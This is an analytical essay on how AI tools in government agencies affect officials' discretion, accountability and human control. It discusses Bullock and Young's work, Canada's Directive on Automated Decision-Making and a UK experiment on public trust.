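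A police chief therefore can't predict how AI will affect officers' judgement from how it affected insurance auditors' judgement. But the evidence for any particular curve is limited. If each case supplied only one point on the scale, two cases could never show a change of direction, since a straight line fits any two points. The claim of a curve therefore has to rest on differences within each case or on theory.

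Bullock and colleagues also suggest that AI may be an "accelerant" that speeds the move to system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that had resisted it. One likely reason is that machine learning does not need a written rule, and nobody could have written one for domestic disputes. Bullock and Young describe another mechanism that does not require full automation. Decision support reduces uncertainty, which lets an agency standardise its work and leaves officials with less discretion overall. Standardised work is easier to automate, as the Dutch student-grants office had already found with much simpler computers.

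A study of Brazil's Environmental Military Police by Aviram and colleagues gives some support to this. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, report that the force moved from "street" to "screen" policing, with location tracking and data analysis. Commanders could follow patrols and check in real time whether officers kept to protocol. Officers said the dashboards led them to favour things the system could measure, such as the frequency of patrols, over their own judgment of a situation. Officers still made the decisions, so the force had moved towards screen-level policing but had not become a system-level force.

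### When closer monitoring helps

Goldsmith and Yang see the Brazilian case as partly good news, because a commander who can see what patrols do can hold officers to account. They argue that AI can strengthen accountability in several ways like this. Spain's SALER system, which looks for financial irregularities in the Valencia region's public procurement, gives senior officials a record they can audit and leaves civil servants free to reject its alerts. In the Swedish municipalities of Mölndal and Malmö, caseworkers helped calibrate the rules that automated their routine work, which gave them a sense of ownership over the results. A Norwegian municipal chatbot gives residents information at any hour, and staff study the anonymised logs to see where people get stuck.

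These examples show that AI and accountability can coexist, but not how often they do, because the article is mainly conceptual and uses its cases as illustrations. Some of the same cases also suggest that AI can weaken accountability. Inspectors who used SALER had trouble understanding its logic and were unsure who was responsible. In Danish job centres, caseworkers noticed that risk scores drew attention to "easier" clients. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that discretion can move into less visible places and that too much monitoring can narrow professional judgement.

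The principal-agent reading of administrative evil partly supports their optimism. Monitoring is the standard remedy for moral hazard, and a good record would reveal a caseworker who skips home visits. In Daniel's case, however, the record would falsely show that the caseworker agreed with the tool. The agency's count of disagreements is a form of monitoring, and it made her afraid to object. The record would be useful to Daniel's parents only if it included the caseworker's opinion from before she saw the score, and if they had access to it.

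### When ordinary bureaucracy is the problem

Heidelberg (2026), in *Obeying Nobody*, doubts that an agency can solve this problem by improving its design. The essay combines Max Weber's account of bureaucracy with Hannah Arendt's idea of the banality of evil, the great harm people do when they fail to think about their actions. Weber regarded impersonality as bureaucracy's "special virtue". Heidelberg argues that this impersonality systematically replaces judgement with procedure, and that AI goes further by moving beyond human thought altogether. In this view, administrative evil is the ordinary moral condition of administration, and thoughtlessness is part of its design.

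Schmitz and Bryson also start from Weber, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Heidelberg's. They describe a bargain in which officials set their own convictions aside and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. This lets an elected government rely on thousands of people who disagree with one another. Heidelberg thinks the same bargain leads people to stop asking whether they are doing harm. Both views have merit. The Dutch official who refused a student money because the student had arrived by car was exercising personal judgement, and a more impersonal office would have treated the student better.

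Heidelberg's thesis is also hard to apply. If administrative evil is the normal condition of every agency, no one can use the thesis to identify which agency is about to remove children unnecessarily. Young and his co-authors partly answer this problem by assuming that the risk varies and that how an agency uses AI can change it. A manager who accepts this has a reason to examine the performance review before buying the tool.

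They have a weaker answer to moral inversion. If everyone from the minister to the caseworker believes that more removals mean safer children, then nobody is hiding anything from a superior, and better information about who did what won't reveal a problem. Such a belief fits the cultural level of their analysis, but a principal-agent model has trouble when the principal shares the mistake. Schmitz and Bryson find some protection in the diversity of officials' moral views, since officials who disagree with an instruction may question it or report it to outsiders. They worry that widespread AI could reduce this diversity. Jun and Lee similarly recommend cultivating judgement. Daniel's caseworker already had it, so her agency would also have to let her use it.

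## What human control requires, and how Young's view relates to Bullock's

Bullock and Young do not want an official involved in every decision, although Daniel's caseworker needed the freedom to use her judgement. Under their matching rule, software handles permits, and they only mildly recommend decision support for foster care and sentencing. They insist on human decision makers only for "moral calculations that create winners and losers" in adverse conditions, sometimes with lives at stake.

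Their reason is that in the hours after a large disaster, people and organisations need "the recognizable accountability of a human face". They add that this need exists whether or not the response is adequate, so the face isn't there to improve the response. If a flood cuts off two districts and the city has boats for only one, residents of the district left without boats will want to know who made that decision, even if it was right.

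### Does the person who answers have to decide?

The argument runs roughly like this: someone must answer for the decision, only a person can answer, so a person must decide.

The first premise is hard to dispute in a democracy, but it is just as true of permits. A city that wrongly refuses a permit owes the applicant an explanation, yet Bullock and Young would still let software issue permits. Their position therefore implies that someone can answer for a decision that no official made.

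The second premise holds if "person" includes organisations that people run. An agency can reverse a decision and pay compensation, although Schmitz and Bryson want lines of accountability to end at human beings.

The conclusion does not follow from either. A minister answers for thousands of decisions made by officials she has never met. To show that whoever answers for a decision must also make it, the argument needs the further premise that they must have controlled the particular case, not just the system that handled it.

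Keeping a person involved in each case also has a drawback. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) describes an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automating street-level work promotes freedom and equality, because citizens no longer depend on an official's arbitrary will. They see this as a reason to support automation, just as it is a reason to support the rule of law. The Dutch student who lost a grant for arriving by car might well agree with them. But their argument addresses the arbitrary power of caseworkers much more than that of the people who design the system.

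For permits, an official who answers for the whole system is probably enough, provided she can see its error rates, can stop it, and has something to lose if she ignores a problem. The city can reverse a wrong refusal, and repeated mistakes show up as a pattern. Foster care is harder. The head of the system could tell Daniel's parents that it is right in 95 cases out of 100, but they still would not know why it picked out their son. By the time an appeal succeeds, he may have spent months away from home.

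In a disaster, an official could approve a rule beforehand, such as sending boats to the hospital first, and let software apply it. A person would then have made the moral choice and could defend it. But Bullock and Young class emergency response as high-discretion work because nobody can foresee the situation. If the hospital has already evacuated, the rule sends boats to an empty building. This unpredictability seems a better reason to have a person decide than the need for a face, but it is less lasting, because it depends on people handling surprises better than AI does.

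### Control over the system in Texas, New York and Canada

Bullock and Young's clearest example of control over individual actions is the self-driving trolleys that the city of Bryan, Texas, began running in 2018. The trolleys had two safety workers on board, either of whom could take over at any moment. They ran short routes at seven to ten miles an hour, and this low speed matters as much as the workers do because it gives them time to notice a mistake and stop it.

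Syracuse, New York, exercises control further from the individual decision. The elected Common Council provides democratic oversight, and in 2020 the city was setting up an outside panel of experts to assess proposed AI systems against a common framework. The city had also kept its own specialists by turning an innovation team, first funded by a philanthropic grant in late 2014, into a permanent office under its chief data officer. Officials had already decided against facial recognition for security cameras and police body cameras because of equity and privacy concerns.

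Bullock and Young offer one episode as proof that this works. Syracuse residents worried that a planned 5G network would cause cancer, so the city council postponed its vote, the city published evidence that the fear was unfounded, and the council then approved the contract. The episode is a good example of open government but weak evidence about AI, because the council was voting on wireless equipment and the city had no AI-assisted decisions to oversee at the time.

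If an agency could adopt only one recommendation, I would choose in-house expertise, because a council or panel can ask useful questions only if someone at the agency can answer them. Bullock and Young advise agencies to train senior managers as well as new recruits, count that training in performance reviews, and keep expertise in house when they contract with vendors.

Canada's federal government has gone furthest in writing such arrangements down, and Bullock and Young present its 2019 directive as a model. The directive sorts automated decision systems into four levels by their likely impact on people, including how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

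| Level | Impact | Who may decide | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | The system alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate | The system alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | High | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

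At every level, a named senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for testing and monitoring the system. At levels I and II, this official answers for the system without deciding each case. At the two higher levels, Canada also requires a human decision maker.

The directive sorts decisions by their impact, whereas Bullock and Young's matching rule sorts them by how much discretion they require. Anna's housing claim requires little discretion, so the matching rule favours automation, but she could lose her home if the claim is wrongly refused. Impact seems the better test of when a person should decide, because Anna would need someone to answer for that loss however simple the calculation was.

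Since then the government has revised the arrangements but kept the four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, sets a system's level using 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Higher-impact systems still require stricter expert review and more human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, states that the rules also cover systems that only score, summarise or recommend, even when an officer makes the final decision.

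The guide leaves out systems that only calculate or apply straightforward legal criteria, so it might not cover the software that got Anna's average income wrong. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt.

Under the 2023 wording, good answers about data quality and consultation can also remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. These answers earn mitigation points, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a score above half of that puts a system at level III, where the requirement applies. A system with 90 risk points starts at 53%, but the deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question also has to pick the lowest-scoring option, so an unknown risk is scored as a small one.

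### When review is only a signature

Canada's higher levels guarantee that a person makes the final decision, but they can't guarantee that the person thinks about it. Suppose staff cuts leave one reviewer with 240 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes per file. Anna can't tell from the name at the bottom of the letter whether anyone looked at her back wages.

This objection is especially relevant to Bullock and Young because their own work with Lecy starts from the shift of discretion into systems. If the real choices lie in the training data and the threshold for a "high risk" rating, a reviewer at the end of the process checks a decision that someone else has mostly made. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, makes a related point in a checklist on human intervention, writing that the effectiveness of oversight depends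 significantly on how an organisation designs it and carries it out (EDPS, 2026).

One answer is to exercise human control at the system level when discretion moves there. *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, a study of AI in UK local authorities, found that when discretion shifts this way, several groups with different knowledge take part in design and implementation. This gives caseworkers a chance to object to a threshold before it affects anybody, though the study doesn't show that their objections succeed.

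Another is to check the reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints and every human override of the system, then use these records to find problems. Such a log would help, but a low override rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. An agency could find out which by slipping in a few cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

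Wuttke and colleagues come closest to testing whether the public wants a human face. In their 2025 experiment, 1,201 people in the United Kingdom each read three short scenarios, one each about tax, welfare and bail. Some scenarios described human officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it with clear benefits. A third group described the AI and its benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could tell how it decided. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions.

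| Scenario | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, state dependent on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, opaque | 5.43 |

Even the favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, although it raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71. The descriptions of risk lowered trust below the level for human officials. The share of people who scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% when the state depended on AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

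In the tax scenario about challenging decisions, a human auditor officially has to sign every assessment, but the auditors are so overloaded that they have become "a mere rubber stamp". People who read scenarios of this kind felt nearly as powerless as those who read about dependency or opacity, so a human signature did not reassure them, at least when they knew it was a formality.

I would not rely on the size of these effects. The risk paragraphs use loaded language, and the one about challenging tax decisions ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", while the human scenarios mention little worse than delays and mistakes. The alarming prose probably explains some of the gap. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel matched to the population on sex, age and political affiliation, which is not a random sample. Most importantly for Bullock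 and Young, no scenario combined AI decisions with effective human review, so the experiment doesn't show whether such review would restore the sense of control.

### Whether anyone can control a perfected bureaucracy

Better review would not satisfy Heidelberg (2024), who argues in *What's old is new* that AI perfects bureaucracy and deepens our commitment to it, though many people hope it will free society from bureaucracy. Heidelberg doubts that regulation can bring AI under meaningful human control, because regulation is the bureaucratic way of controlling things. More democracy won't help either, in Heidelberg's view, because mass democracy already depends on bureaucracy.

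The Canadian arrangements give this some support. The government wrote a questionnaire that assigns a score to software used to score people. A department can complete all 106 questions without anyone asking whether it should build the system.

But people can depend on bureaucracy and still control it. An Australian or Dutch court can overturn an agency's decision, and a legislature can abolish the agency. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, draws a similar comparison but reaches a less bleak conclusion. It treats machines, bureaucracies and markets as posing analogous problems of control, which makes machine intelligence look less unique. If that is right, governments have long experience to draw on. CSET also warns that the three exchange data and evolve together, which complicates regulation, so the old remedies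 may need a lot of adapting. Heidelberg is persuasive about the temptation to answer every problem with another form, but much less persuasive about the impossibility of control.

### The handbook chapter Young and Bullock wrote together

Young has also written about loss of control in the 2022 handbook chapter with Bullock, Huang and Kim. They name two critical challenges, dehumanisation and the loss of human control, and use two classic theorists of organisation to break these down into six.

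Max Weber's ideal type of bureaucracy is a hierarchy of trained specialists who apply written rules under supervision. Three of the six challenges are easiest to understand against that picture:

1. Human officials have fewer tasks left to do.
2. Managers lose control. A supervisor can instruct a caseworker, but may have no way to instruct a vendor's model.
3. The structure of the bureaucracy changes, as when a student-grants office replaces its assessors with system designers.

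Herbert Simon studied how people in organisations make decisions. His main idea, bounded rationality, is that they have limited information, time and attention, so they settle for an option that is good enough. The other three challenges fit his work better:

4. AI reshapes those limits. A caseworker can draw on patterns from thousands of old cases, but may see them only as a single number.
5. The organisation's values may drift from the public's. A tool that an agency rewards for finding overpayments will miss people it has underpaid.
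6. The balance between formal and informal communication shifts. A dashboard may replace the phone call in which a teacher mentions the grandmother upstairs.

The chapter's remedy is to adjust the mix of hierarchy, specialisation, facts and human judgement so that agencies can keep AI while "preserving and reasserting human dignity and control". It adds the awkward qualification that Weber's and Simon's ideas may become less relevant in hybrid bureaucracies of humans and machines.

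It is reasonable to worry that Weber's and Simon's theories fit hybrid agencies poorly. Weber's hierarchy works partly because officials have careers to protect, and Simon's theory is about the limits of human attention. An AI model has no career, and its limits are different. But if the theories fit poorly, a remedy that relies on hierarchy and bounded rationality may fit poorly too. The chapter is more useful as a list of what to watch than as a plan for keeping control.

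### Where Bullock goes further

Bullock addresses larger questions in his work without Young. His 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, covers official discretion, as Young's first AI paper does, but it also covers existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2022 he published *Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control* with Huang and Kim, who also wrote the handbook chapter with him and Young.

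*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), has the widest scope. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at or above the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society keep each other in check.

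AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state with constant surveillance could become what the three authors call a "despotic Leviathan". If companies and private groups gained these abilities faster than the state did, the state could lose its legitimacy and become an "absent Leviathan". For example, a housing agency might use AGI to watch every tenant, or it might find that people no longer obey it.

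The paper traces these dangers through individual decisions, the structure of agencies and the democratic process, much like the micro, meso and macro levels that Bullock and Young had used earlier. It also gives a good example of why an AI model's ability alone changes little. In one field trial, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

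| | Young, with co-authors | Bullock, without Young |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The decision task and the agency | Increasingly the state, free society and humanity |
| Main danger | Unnecessary harm that nobody can fully answer for | State power that grows too strong or collapses, and existential risk |
| Remedy | Fit the tool to the task, build expertise, keep people in the hardest decisions | Technical safeguards, institutions with meaningful human oversight, adaptive regulation, new forms of citizen participation |

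The left-hand column is mostly Bullock's work too, so the two views differ mainly in scope. The two levels can still conflict. An agency might adopt a tool that passes Bullock and Young's tests because it makes fewer errors, treats every group fairly and has an official responsible for it. If every agency did the same and they pooled their data, the result could be the surveillance state that the 2025 paper warns about, and assessing each task separately would not reveal that risk.

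Young has taken no public position on existential risk, AGI, or whether governments should limit how capable AI becomes. By co-writing the handbook chapter, he accepted that public organisations may lose control of their own work, a much weaker claim than that humanity will lose control of AI. He also hasn't said whether an official who answers for a whole system would be enough in foster care or sentencing, where in his work with Bullock he recommends decision support but doesn't quite insist on it.
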